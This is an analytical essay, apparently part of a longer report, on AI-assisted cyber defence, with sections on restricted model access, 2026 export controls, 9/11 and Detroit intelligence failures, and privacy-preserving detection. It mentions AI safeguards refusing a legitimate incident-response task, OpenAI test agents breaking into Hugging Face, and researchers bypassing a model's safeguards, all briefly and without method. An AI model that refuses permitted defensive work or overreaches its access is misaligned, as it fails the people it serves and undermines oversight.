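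Within two months the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

These are sensible criteria for choosing members, but a private company wrote them and decided who met them. Membership also has commercial value. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and their smaller competitors were not among the launch partners. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that open release is the fastest way to give everyone, "not just the biggest companies", the capabilities attackers have. His business depends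 on open models, so he has an interest in whether models are released openly, as Anthropic does.

Anthropic replies that attackers would get an open model too. It said in June that it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level hacking ability, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Organisations outside the programme still benefit from it. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital gets the fix without using Mythos. The hospital gains less if its weak point is a scheduling program written by a local firm.

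The case for restricted access depends on how defenders use the extra time it gives them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. So far, repairs have been slow. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws by October. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. The two totals probably cover different sets of software, and VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data.

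Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, more than 35,000 findings had no recorded fix. At the average rate so far of 31 fixes a month, clearing them would take almost a century. The real rate must be higher, since maintainers may repair a flaw without anyone updating the record, but it would have to be much higher for the head start to be very valuable. Anthropic agrees that checking, disclosing and patching flaws is now the bottleneck.

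Anthropic had also made only 7,349 of the findings public, leaving about 30,000 that most outsiders don't know about. Keeping findings private until somebody fixes them is normal practice, and some may be trivial or wrong. But an intruder who stole the full list, or a government that obtained it by court order, could use it to find many weaknesses in other people's systems.

### The export controls of June 2026

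Anthropic controlled access to its models only as long as the US government allowed it to. On 9 June, it released Mythos 5 to trusted Glasswing partners and Fable 5, a version with much stronger safeguards, to the general public. Three days later, the government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

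The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, could find the same flaws. Anthropic was testing its own product, but researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

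On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models four days later, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad. A foreign water company that had built its defence around Mythos 5 would have had to wait for the US government's decision.

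The government also gained some influence over later models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

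There is a good case for letting a government stop the release of a dangerous model, because ministers answer to voters, unlike a company's executives, who answer to its owners. Anthropic says it supports such a power if the process is transparent, fair and set out in law. But an official who can decide which hospitals get the best defence, at a few hours' notice and without giving reasons, can also use that power to reward friends. The record contains no evidence that this happened in June.

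### When the model refuses to help

A supplier can also deny help without making a decision about that particular customer. When the OpenAI test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's security team first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

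The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. They used it to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on their own machines also kept the stolen passwords in the log inside the company.

Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is correct, the June dispute may have made the refusals more likely. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests. Nobody has shown that this filter caused the refusals at Hugging Face.

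Delangue and David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, both took the episode as evidence against restrictions. Sacks wrote that there was no reason to stop American models from doing what Chinese models do freely. His argument is sound for tasks that GLM-5.2 can do, because an attacker could download it as easily as Hugging Face did, and a refusal by a commercial model therefore hinders mainly honest customers. It does not apply to abilities that only the best closed models have, which are the ones Glasswing restricts. Hugging Face itself was more cautious, saying that the incident was no argument against safety measures and advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

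Suppliers could instead verify defenders in advance. Diana Kelley of Noma Security complained that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Her claim may be too strong, since Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program for specific defensive tasks. By October it had merged the programme with Glasswing into three tiers of access, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Verification helps only those who apply before the break-in, and the supplier still decides who qualifies. Hugging Face did not need the supplier's approval because it had the hardware and staff to run a large model itself, which few hospitals have.

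### Who decides what the defence is for?

Anthropic has also tried to limit how its most powerful customer may use Claude. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed over terms, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) explains. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

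The courts have split because the Pentagon relied on two different statutes. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the 2–1 ruling supports limits on the use of Claude by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider continued use of Claude in its systems a security risk.

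The Pentagon's position is reasonable in that elected governments should decide how to defend a country, and a general cannot plan around software whose maker may object halfway through an operation. But "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit on surveillance if lawyers can interpret a law as broadly as they did for phone records. A contract that explicitly bans mass surveillance rules out some uses that a broad reading of the law might allow.

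A supplier's refusal is also a fragile protection, since its unelected executives can change their minds. It matters most when the buyer has no other supplier. Buying from several companies would protect the Pentagon if one withdrew its model in a crisis, but would also make it easier to replace a company that refused to help watch Americans, unless the others refused too.

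## What is lost when defenders do not pool what they know?

A hospital that buys its defence from several suppliers is harder for any one of them to bully, but each supplier sees only part of what an attacker does. When separate organisations hold information and do not combine it, this is called stovepiping, and avoiding it is the main argument for giving one controller everything.

People who argue that defenders should pool what they know usually start with 11 September 2001, when nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Congress set up the 9/11 Commission to find out why nobody had stopped them. Its 2004 report traces what each agency knew and when, often to the exact day.

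### Who knew what before September 11

In late 1999 the NSA analysed the communications of three men it knew only as Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Intelligence officials rightly suspected that Khalid and Nawaf were plotting something. The CIA had Khalid and his companions watched at a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000, then lost track of them in Bangkok. Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi landed in Los Angeles on 15 January and were among the hijackers on 11 September 2001.

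*Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, shows how easily Nawaf could have been identified. The NSA could have worked out his probable full name from its own database. With that name, the State Department would have found that it had issued him a US visa in Jeddah at almost the same time as Mihdhar's. But the NSA waited for another agency to request the search, and none did.

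The table gives later examples from another chapter, the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*.

| Date | Who knew | What they knew | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | CIA | Mihdhar had a US visa | FBI |
| March 2000 | CIA | Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | FBI |
| January 2001 | CIA | Mihdhar had been at a meeting with Khallad, who helped direct the bombing of the warship USS *Cole* | The FBI's main *Cole* investigators |
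| July 2001 | FBI, Phoenix | Many people of interest to investigators were attending flight schools in Arizona | FBI managers in Washington |
| August 2001 | FBI, Minneapolis, and the CIA's director | A suspected extremist was learning to fly a Boeing 747 | The FBI's acting director |

On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst and a CIA analyst met in New York with the FBI agents investigating the *Cole* bombing. The FBI analyst showed the agents surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and they asked why the men in them were being followed and photographed. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and the link to Khallad, but did not volunteer any of this. He later told investigators that he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information.

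The FBI analyst had NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The agents already knew of the facility from an earlier case and would have been very interested. But the reports came with a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission, so she kept quiet too. Two days later Mihdhar received a new US visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

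The search for Mihdhar began in late August, after another FBI analyst, working at the CIA, found the old cables while reviewing the files in her free time. Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who had been using their real names in the United States, went on the watchlist on 24 August. FBI headquarters then asked New York to find Mihdhar, but labelled the request "routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. New York gave the job to one agent. The agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, asked the Los Angeles office for help on 11 September.

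The FBI also failed to combine what its own offices knew. In July an agent in Phoenix sent headquarters a memo saying that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, and recommended that the FBI list the schools and contact them. The managers he addressed it to did not see it until after the attacks. In August the Minneapolis office investigated Zacarias Moussaoui. He had $32,000 in the bank that he couldn't plausibly explain, and he wanted to take off and land a 747 despite knowing little about flying. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa.

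The Minneapolis agents wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop under FISA, which required evidence that he was working for a foreign power. Headquarters decided they didn't have enough evidence. But Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist already cooperating with investigators, could have told them that Moussaoui had been in the Afghan training camps. He recognised Moussaoui after the attacks. On 13 September British intelligence learned that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda camp, and told the Americans the same day.

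### The wall

Part of the trouble was the restrictions that separated intelligence work from criminal investigations, which officials called "the wall". The Congressional Research Service's *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information* traces these restrictions to a determination to stop the government spying on Americans. Courts interpreted FISA as allowing a search only if its primary purpose was to gather foreign intelligence, since prosecutors could otherwise use FISA to avoid the rules for criminal warrants.

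In 1995 the attorney general issued procedures that required intelligence to be shared with prosecutors and regulated how. According to the 9/11 Commission, officials misunderstood them almost immediately. A Justice Department office made itself the sole gatekeeper, a role the procedures did not give it, and threatened to stop taking the FBI's warrant requests to court if anyone bypassed it. The FBI's deputy director told agents that sharing too much could damage their careers. Agents came to believe that they could not share any FISA material with colleagues working on criminal cases, and eventually that they could not share any intelligence with them.

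When one of the *Cole* agents asked to join the search for Mihdhar in August 2001, the FBI analyst told him that the wall prevented it and that he had to destroy his copy of the request. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die". The 9/11 Commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules. He could have looked for Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* investigation, and the NSA had already approved sharing its information with him.

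Congress lowered the wall in the Patriot Act. Discussing a study of the wall by the Commission's staff, the Federation of American Scientists infers that if the law did not cause the problem, changing it may not fix it. In Mihdhar's case, one page of clear guidance and a lawyer available by phone might have been enough without a change in the law. They would not have helped with the CIA's failure to share information, which had little to do with the wall.

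### Does the pattern appear only in hindsight?

Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the warnings before Pearl Harbor, wrote that "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". Beforehand it is one of a great many signals, most of which mean nothing. The 9/11 Commission quotes her and accepts that hindsight affects its own account too. It also reports that Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that there were tens of thousands of warnings of terrorist threats, and probably hundreds of thousands.

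Richard Posner, a federal judge, took this point further in two books on intelligence reform. Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, quotes his paradox that a surprise attack is more likely to succeed when the attacker is weak and success seems unlikely. Victims discount such attacks, and there are far more possible unlikely attacks by weak enemies than likely ones by strong enemies, so no agency can prepare for them all. Posner thinks governments are probably close to the limit of what they can prevent, and that reorganising the agencies solves some problems by making others worse. Falkenrath (2004), in *The 9/11 Commission Report*, praises the Commission's history but complains that it does not explain how different policies could have prevented the attacks.

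The hindsight objection is strong in the case of the Phoenix memo. Its author was worried about explosives on aircraft, not suicide pilots, and the Commission doubts that acting on his advice would have uncovered the plot. The objection is much weaker in Mihdhar's case. The CIA had good reason to suspect him by January 2001, and in June the New York agents asked the right questions about the photographs while a man who could have answered them was in the room.

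It is hard to say whether better intelligence sharing would have prevented the September 11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission thought that putting Mihdhar and Hazmi on a watchlist would probably not have been enough by itself, because neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda found ways to proceed when other operatives failed to enter the country. But it thought arresting them in August 2001 could have derailed the plan. Better sharing would therefore have given the government a decent chance of stopping the attacks, which is less than some advocates of integration claim but still matters a great deal when thousands of lives are at stake.

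In *Uncertain Shield*, a review of Posner's second book for the CIA's journal, Moskowitz (2006) agrees that most intelligence failures are not failures of organisation. But he argues that agencies can do better even if perfection is impossible, and he thinks a freer flow of information would help them greatly. His difficulty is that nobody knows what a good success rate would be. A baseball player who gets a hit three times in ten is a star, but intelligence agencies have no such average to be judged against.

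Posner's second objection, which matters more for the design of a defence, is that centralising intelligence makes competitive analysis harder. In competitive analysis, separate teams study the same problem and may catch each other's mistakes. But teams can share data without reporting to the same boss. The 9/11 Commission, the best-known critic of stovepiping, wanted a stronger national intelligence director and a joint counterterrorism centre, but it proposed that each agency keep its own database and let the others search it, rather than put everything in a single store. Its plan included limits on who could open which records and a log of every query.

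### The Detroit bomb

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it descended into Detroit, but his bomb failed to explode properly. Congress had already created the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), with access to every intelligence agency's databases, to combine the kind of information that nobody had put together before the September 11 attacks.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists fourteen points of failure. By a rough count, only four involve reports that failed to reach someone who needed them. The CIA, for example, did not circulate one important report until after the attack, and a misconfigured computer profile kept an FBI analyst from reading reports in the FBI's own systems.

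Most of the other failures involve people who had the necessary information or authority and did not use it. Abdulmutallab's father had met American officials, and the embassy in Nigeria recommended putting his son on the No Fly List. Staff at CIA headquarters and NCTC decided there was too little evidence against the son. NCTC's watchlisting office did not look for more, because it normally just processed the information it received. A consular officer also missed Abdulmutallab's valid US visa, which a search allowing for variant spellings would probably have found.

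Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that this was a failure to connect and understand intelligence, whereas the failure in 2001 was in collecting and sharing it. Two senators on the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, thought he overstated the contrast, since some of the same errors had occurred before 2001. But they found that the CIA and NCTC each had access to all the relevant reports, and they blamed a lack of clear responsibility. NCTC had told the committee that no single agency was solely responsible for piecing the intelligence together, and nobody at NCTC had the job of following every threat. The senators welcomed overlapping work as a check on mistakes, provided that one agency was accountable for the result.

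The case shows that access is not enough, though AI may make access more valuable than it was in 2009. Analysts then had to search several databases by hand and connect the results from memory. A language model could compare a father's warning with every report that mentioned a young Nigerian in Yemen, and do the same for thousands of other names overnight. This is probably the best reason to expect more from pooling now than in 2009. But someone would still have to decide how much evidence justifies keeping a man off an aircraft. Officials told the committee that these reports were among thousands and that other threats had seemed more pressing.

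### What did wider sharing cost?

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks more than 250,000 State Department cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. The State Department had made the cables available on a secret military network as part of a post-2001 drive to share more information. An analyst studying Iraqi militias had no obvious need for cables from Reykjavik, but Manning could read them and copy them in bulk. The State Department responded by cutting the military network off from its cable database, so users who had leaked nothing also lost access.

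The NSA let Snowden, a contractor with the broad access of a systems administrator, copy an enormous number of its secrets. His disclosures exposed the phone records programme but also revealed intelligence methods.

The chance of such a leak rises roughly in proportion to the number of people with access. Suppose one in a million people with access leaks in bulk each year. A leak would then happen about every two years if 500,000 people had access, and about every 200 years if 5,000 did. The benefit of wider access grows more slowly, because the first few specialists to read a cable are much more likely to notice something than the hundred-thousandth reader.

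The Commission's plan allowed for some of this by controlling access to particular records and logging queries. But a log is useful only if somebody reads it before the copying is finished, so a shared system also needs to limit how much one person can download. Few analysts need more than a few hundred cables a day. With a limit of 500 a day, Manning would have needed well over a year to copy them all.

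### How much does pooling improve detection?

The historical cases can't show how often pooling would help, because investigators study the attacks that happened. Decentralised detection theory offers a way to calculate this under stated assumptions. Robert Tenney and Nils Sandell published the founding paper in 1981, on sensors that each decide using only their own observations.

Suppose nine security services each watch a different network and take one reading of how unusual its traffic is. On a normal day the readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. During an attack the mean rises to 1. A single reading is weak evidence of an attack, because it exceeds 1 on about 16% of normal days and only 50% of attack days.

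Now let each service send a central office one bit: "yes" if its reading exceeds 1, and "no" otherwise. The office raises the alarm if at least six of the nine say yes. If *p* is the chance that one service says yes, the chance of an alarm is the sum, for *j* = 6, 7, 8 and 9, of

C(9, *j*) × *p*<sup>*j*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>9−*j*</sup>.

C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* services out of nine, which is 84, 36, 9 and 1 for *j* = 6, 7, 8 and 9. During an attack *p* is ½, so all 512 combinations of yes and no are equally likely. The office detects the attack in 130 of them, or about 25%. On a normal day *p* is 0.159, and the sum is about 0.09%.

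If the services send their full readings instead, the office can average them. The average of nine independent readings has a standard deviation of 1/√9, or one-third. To keep false alarms at 0.09%, the office must set its threshold 3.12 of these standard deviations above the normal mean, at 3.12 × ⅓ = 1.04. During an attack the average is centred on 1, only 0.12 standard deviations below the threshold, so the office detects about 45% of attacks.

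A service working alone would need a threshold of 3.12 for the same rate of false alarms. That is 2.12 standard deviations above the mean reading during an attack, so the service would detect about 1.7% of attacks.

| What the services share | False alarms | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one service alone) | 0.09% | 1.7% |
| One yes or no each | 0.09% | 25% |
| Full readings | 0.09% | 45% |

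One bit from each service therefore recovers a little over half of the gain from pooling everything. Full readings from only six of the services would also detect about 25% of attacks, so reducing the readings to yes or no lowers detection as much as losing three services. Requiring five or seven votes does no better if the services adjust their threshold to keep false alarms constant. Sending a grade from one to four would recover more of the gain but would also reveal more.

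Tenney and Sandell proved that when the readings are independent, each sensor should compare its evidence with a threshold, but that the best threshold for one sensor depends on the thresholds of the others. The services therefore have to agree on their rules even if they never exchange raw data. John Tsitsiklis showed in 1988 that this is easier in a very large group of identical sensors, because they can all use the same rule with almost no loss of accuracy.

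The weak assumption is that the readings are independent, meaning that once you know whether an attack is under way, you can't learn anything more about one service's reading from another's. If all nine services used the same vendor's model, a harmless software update might raise all their readings together. If the readings were always identical, one vote would always mean at least six, and the office would raise a false alarm on 16% of normal days instead of 0.09%. Pooling the full readings wouldn't help either, because nine copies of a reading contain no more information than one.

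The model can also understate the value of pooling because it assumes that every service holds the same kind of evidence. In January 2000, the agencies held facts that mattered only in combination. The NSA had reason to suspect someone called Nawaf, and the State Department had a visa record for Nawaf al-Hazmi. If asked to vote on whether Hazmi was dangerous, the State Department would presumably have voted no. Voting loses this kind of evidence, but agencies can find it by matching names across their databases. Cryptographic methods let them find matches without revealing the other records.

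### Screening everybody

Pooling looks less impressive when officials search a whole population for a few attackers. Suppose a country has 50 million people, 100 of whom are plotting attacks, and nine agencies each hold one reading on every person, with the same bell curves as before. At a false alarm rate of 0.09%, the agencies will flag 45,000 innocent people. If they pool their full readings, they will also flag 45 plotters, so about one flag in 1,000 will be correct. If each flag takes an investigator a week to check, the work will occupy about 900 investigators for a year, and the agencies will still have missed 55 plotters.

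The agencies could raise the threshold until they flagged only 450 innocent people, but they would then catch only about 10 of the plotters. No threshold solves this problem, because only one person in 500,000 is a plotter.

The same test works very well if investigators start with a lead. Suppose the 100 plotters are all among 10,000 people who have been in contact with known terrorists. At the original threshold, the pooled test flags 45 plotters and only about nine innocent people, so five flags in six are correct. The improvement comes entirely from the higher share of plotters, which is now one person in 100.

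In 2001 the CIA had Mihdhar's name, and asking the other agencies about him would have been far more useful than scoring every resident of the United States. Network defenders can often start from a specific lead too. A hospital that finds a strange address in its logs can ask a thousand other organisations whether they have seen it, without anyone keeping a permanent record of all their traffic. This doesn't work against an attack spread so thinly that nobody has a reason to ask.

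## Can threats be detected without pooling the raw data?

A hospital that finds a suspicious address in its logs can warn others by sending them only the address. This is the simplest kind of federated detection, in which parties detect threats together but each keeps its raw data and shares only derived results. More elaborate kinds use cryptography to compare lists, train models or add up counts. They differ in who learns what, and in how much less they detect than they would with pooled data.

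### Sharing indicators

A threat indicator is a piece of evidence of an attack, such as the address of a server that controls malware, or the hash of a malicious file (a short fingerprint computed from its contents). Defenders write indicators in a standard format called STIX and exchange them using a protocol called TAXII. Many also use MISP, an open-source platform where members of a group post indicators and comment on them. If a hospital posts an address, the other members learn the address and can guess that the hospital had some contact with it, but they don't see the hospital's traffic or its patients' records.

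Indicators work well against attackers who reuse their tools. But an attacker can change a file's hash by changing one byte, and can rent a new server in minutes. Coverage is also patchy. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared two leading commercial suppliers. For 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4% of the suppliers' indicators overlapped on average. Unless most of the indicators were worthless, each supplier was probably missing a great deal.

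The US government runs a free exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through it had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. The count of indicators is a crude measure of usefulness, since a million stale addresses are less useful than one that an attacker is using today. Still, a fall that large suggests the exchange depended heavily on very few contributors.

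American companies share threat indicators, such as a server's address, under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators with the government or each other (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). They must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The government may use what it receives for a few purposes besides cyber defence, such as preventing a death or prosecuting identity theft. This leaves some room for mandate creep, but an official can do much less with indicators than with a hospital's full logs.

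The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since passed only short extensions, with some lapses. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Only the House version of the bill included one. Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, will support a long renewal only if Congress also bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

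The business groups say that the speed of sharing depends on the law, but the evidence is mixed. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. However, a year of short extensions is a poor test, because companies that expected Congress to renew the law may have kept sharing.

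### Comparing secret lists

The police may not want to publish a list of 10,000 server addresses from an investigation, because the suspects could find out. A hospital may be just as reluctant to hand over every address its staff have contacted, because the list could reveal who is looking for another job. Private set intersection lets two parties find the items that are on both their lists without revealing the rest.

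Exchanging hashes of the addresses would not be enough. The older and still common system of internet addresses has only about 4.3 billion of them, so anyone who received the hashes could hash every possible address and look up the answers. A better method uses two secret keys that give the same result in either order:

1. The hospital scrambles each of its addresses with its key, *a*, and sends the results to the police.
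2. The police scramble these again with their own key, *b*, and return them in the same order. They also send their own list, scrambled with *b*.
3. The hospital scrambles the police list with *a*. An address on both lists now has the same doubly scrambled value, so the hospital can find the matches.

To scramble a number, each party raises it to the power of its key and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. Suppose the prime is 23, the hospital's key *a* is 4, the police's key *b* is 5, and the number 3 represents an address. The hospital computes 3<sup>4</sup> = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12, and the police then compute 12<sup>5</sup>, which leaves 18. If the police go first, 3<sup>5</sup> leaves 13, and 13<sup>4</sup> also leaves 18. With a prime hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to work backwards with an ordinary computer.

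The hospital learns which of its addresses are on the police list, and how long that list is. The police learn only how many addresses the hospital checked. If the parties swap roles and the police receive the matches, the method becomes much more intrusive. The police could fill their list with the addresses of newspapers' tip lines, and the hospital could not tell, because the scrambling hides what is on the list. Someone independent would have to approve the list first.

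The basic method also finds only exact matches. "Nawaf" would not match "Nawaf al-Hazmi", and a misspelling like the one that hid Abdulmutallab's visa would also prevent a match. The parties can agree to enter several spellings of each name, though this produces more false matches.

### Training a shared model

Comparing lists finds only threats that somebody already suspects. To recognise new attacks, hospitals might want a model trained on data from all their networks. In federated learning, a central server sends the same model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own logs and returns the changes to the model's parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates, sends out the improved model and starts another round. Each hospital keeps its logs, but the server has access to every hospital's update, and all the hospitals receive the finished model.

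An update can reveal the data behind it. Take a tiny model that scores an employee's behaviour as

*s* = *wx* + *c*,

where *x* is the number of files the employee opened, and *w* and *c* are the parameters. If *y* is the correct score, training tries to reduce the squared error, (*s* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>. To do so it calculates how fast the error changes with each parameter. The answers are 2(*s* − *y*)*x* for *w* and 2(*s* − *y*) for *c*. Dividing the first by the second gives *x*. If a hospital trains on one employee and sends the values 148 and 4, the server can work out that the employee opened 37 files.

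Reconstructing raw data from a hospital's model updates is much harder if the hospital averages over thousands of employees before sending anything. But larger models have many more parameters, so their updates give an attacker more information, and researchers have reconstructed recognisable pictures from the updates of image models.

### Adding up secret numbers

The server needs only the sum of the updates to calculate their average, and secure aggregation lets it compute that sum without seeing any single update. The method also works for simple counts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have had 4, 0 and 7 alerts about the same kind of attack. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one hospital adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. The masks are 5 for A and B, 9 for A and C, and 2 for B and C.

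- A sends 4 + 5 + 9 = 18.
- B sends 0 − 5 + 2 = −3.
- C sends 7 − 9 − 2 = −4.

The server adds 18, −3 and −4 and gets 11, the true total, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Masks this small would let the server infer something about the original numbers, so real systems choose them from an enormous range and let the totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each number the server receives then looks completely random on its own.

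The server learns only the total. But if it tells the hospitals the total, B and C can combine their counts and work out that A had 4 alerts. With a thousand hospitals, 999 would have to cooperate to work out the remaining hospital's count.

If C goes offline before sending its number, the server gets 18 − 3 = 15, even though A and B had only 4 alerts between them. Working systems therefore give each hospital pieces of the others' secrets, so that enough of the remaining hospitals can remove the missing one's masks. Enough dishonest hospitals can also use those pieces to expose an honest hospital's number.

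### Noise and rare events

Totals can leak information even when the cryptography is perfect. A controller that gets the total number of alerts for all three hospitals (11), then the total for B and C alone (7), can subtract to find that A had 4. Differential privacy limits this leakage by adding random noise to the totals.

The definition compares two sets of records, *D* and *D*′, that differ by one alert. A method *M* of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible answers,

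P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*).

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.5, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.65, so including one alert can make any answer at most 65% more likely.

For a count, adding noise from the Laplace distribution achieves this. The distribution peaks sharply at zero and falls off evenly on both sides. Its scale must be 1/ε, which is 2 here, so its standard deviation is 2√2, or about 2.8. The published total for the three hospitals will then be between 8 and 14 about 78% of the time, so it will still be fairly clear that something unusual is happening.

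The noise hides a single alert. Suppose the server raises the alarm when the noisy total exceeds 7.8, which happens 1% of the time when there are no alerts. With 11 alerts, it raises the alarm about 90% of the time, but with one alert, only 1.65% of the time.

Better statistics can't fix this, because the definition itself sets the limit at 1.65%. A method that hides from everybody whether an event happened also hides it from the defenders. This is a serious drawback when an attack begins with one odd login at one hospital.

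The amount of noise in the total also depends on who adds it. If a trusted party adds noise once to the total for 1,000 hospitals, the standard deviation is still 2.8. If the hospitals trust nobody and each adds its own, the standard deviation of the total rises to 2.8 × √1,000, or about 89. Hiding a hospital's entire count requires even more noise, because one hospital can change the total by more than one alert.

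A controller can also average out the noise by asking the same question repeatedly. Averaging 100 answers reduces the standard deviation to 0.28, which makes one alert easy to detect. The system therefore needs a budget for the total ε of all its answers and must refuse further questions once the budget runs out.

Designers can avoid much of the loss of accuracy by adding noise only where it protects somebody. Hospitals can share a malicious file's exact hash, but report statistics about staff as noisy totals to protect the privacy of people such as the nurse who opened the file. This is harder for attacks that look like ordinary behaviour, because evidence about the attacker is also evidence about a nurse.

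### What do the trials show?

In 2022 and 2023, the British and American governments ran a competition for privacy-preserving systems that could detect financial crime or forecast pandemics. According to UKRI's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners*, teams proposed designs and then built them, and independent red teams then attacked the systems to try to reconstruct the sensitive data. The rules in DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge* required each team to submit both a centralised and a federated version of its model, which is the right comparison for measuring how much performance is lost by protecting privacy.

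One of the British winners, the fraud detection company Featurespace (2023), says that it had the highest accuracy in the UK competition for detecting financial crime. That compares it only with other privacy-preserving designs, so it doesn't show how much detection it lost by not pooling the data. The red teams are better evidence, because they had a strong incentive to find leaks and the judges considered their attacks when choosing the winners.

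Project Aurora gives a clearer comparison. In this project, the BIS, which serves the world's central banks, tested ways of finding money launderers in artificial payment data. The data covered more than 155,000 accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries, according to the BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. The table shows the best result for each arrangement and compares its false alarms with those from the fixed rules that each bank might use on its own.

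| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, each bank alone | Up to 25% | – |
| Machine learning, each bank alone | More than twice as many | About 40% |
| Pooling within each country, with privacy tools | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| Pooling within each country, federated learning between countries | 70% | Over 75% |
| Federated learning between all banks | Slightly below 70% | 40% |
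| Pooling across borders, with privacy tools | About 75% | 80% |
| Pooling across borders, raw data | About 80% | Over 75% |

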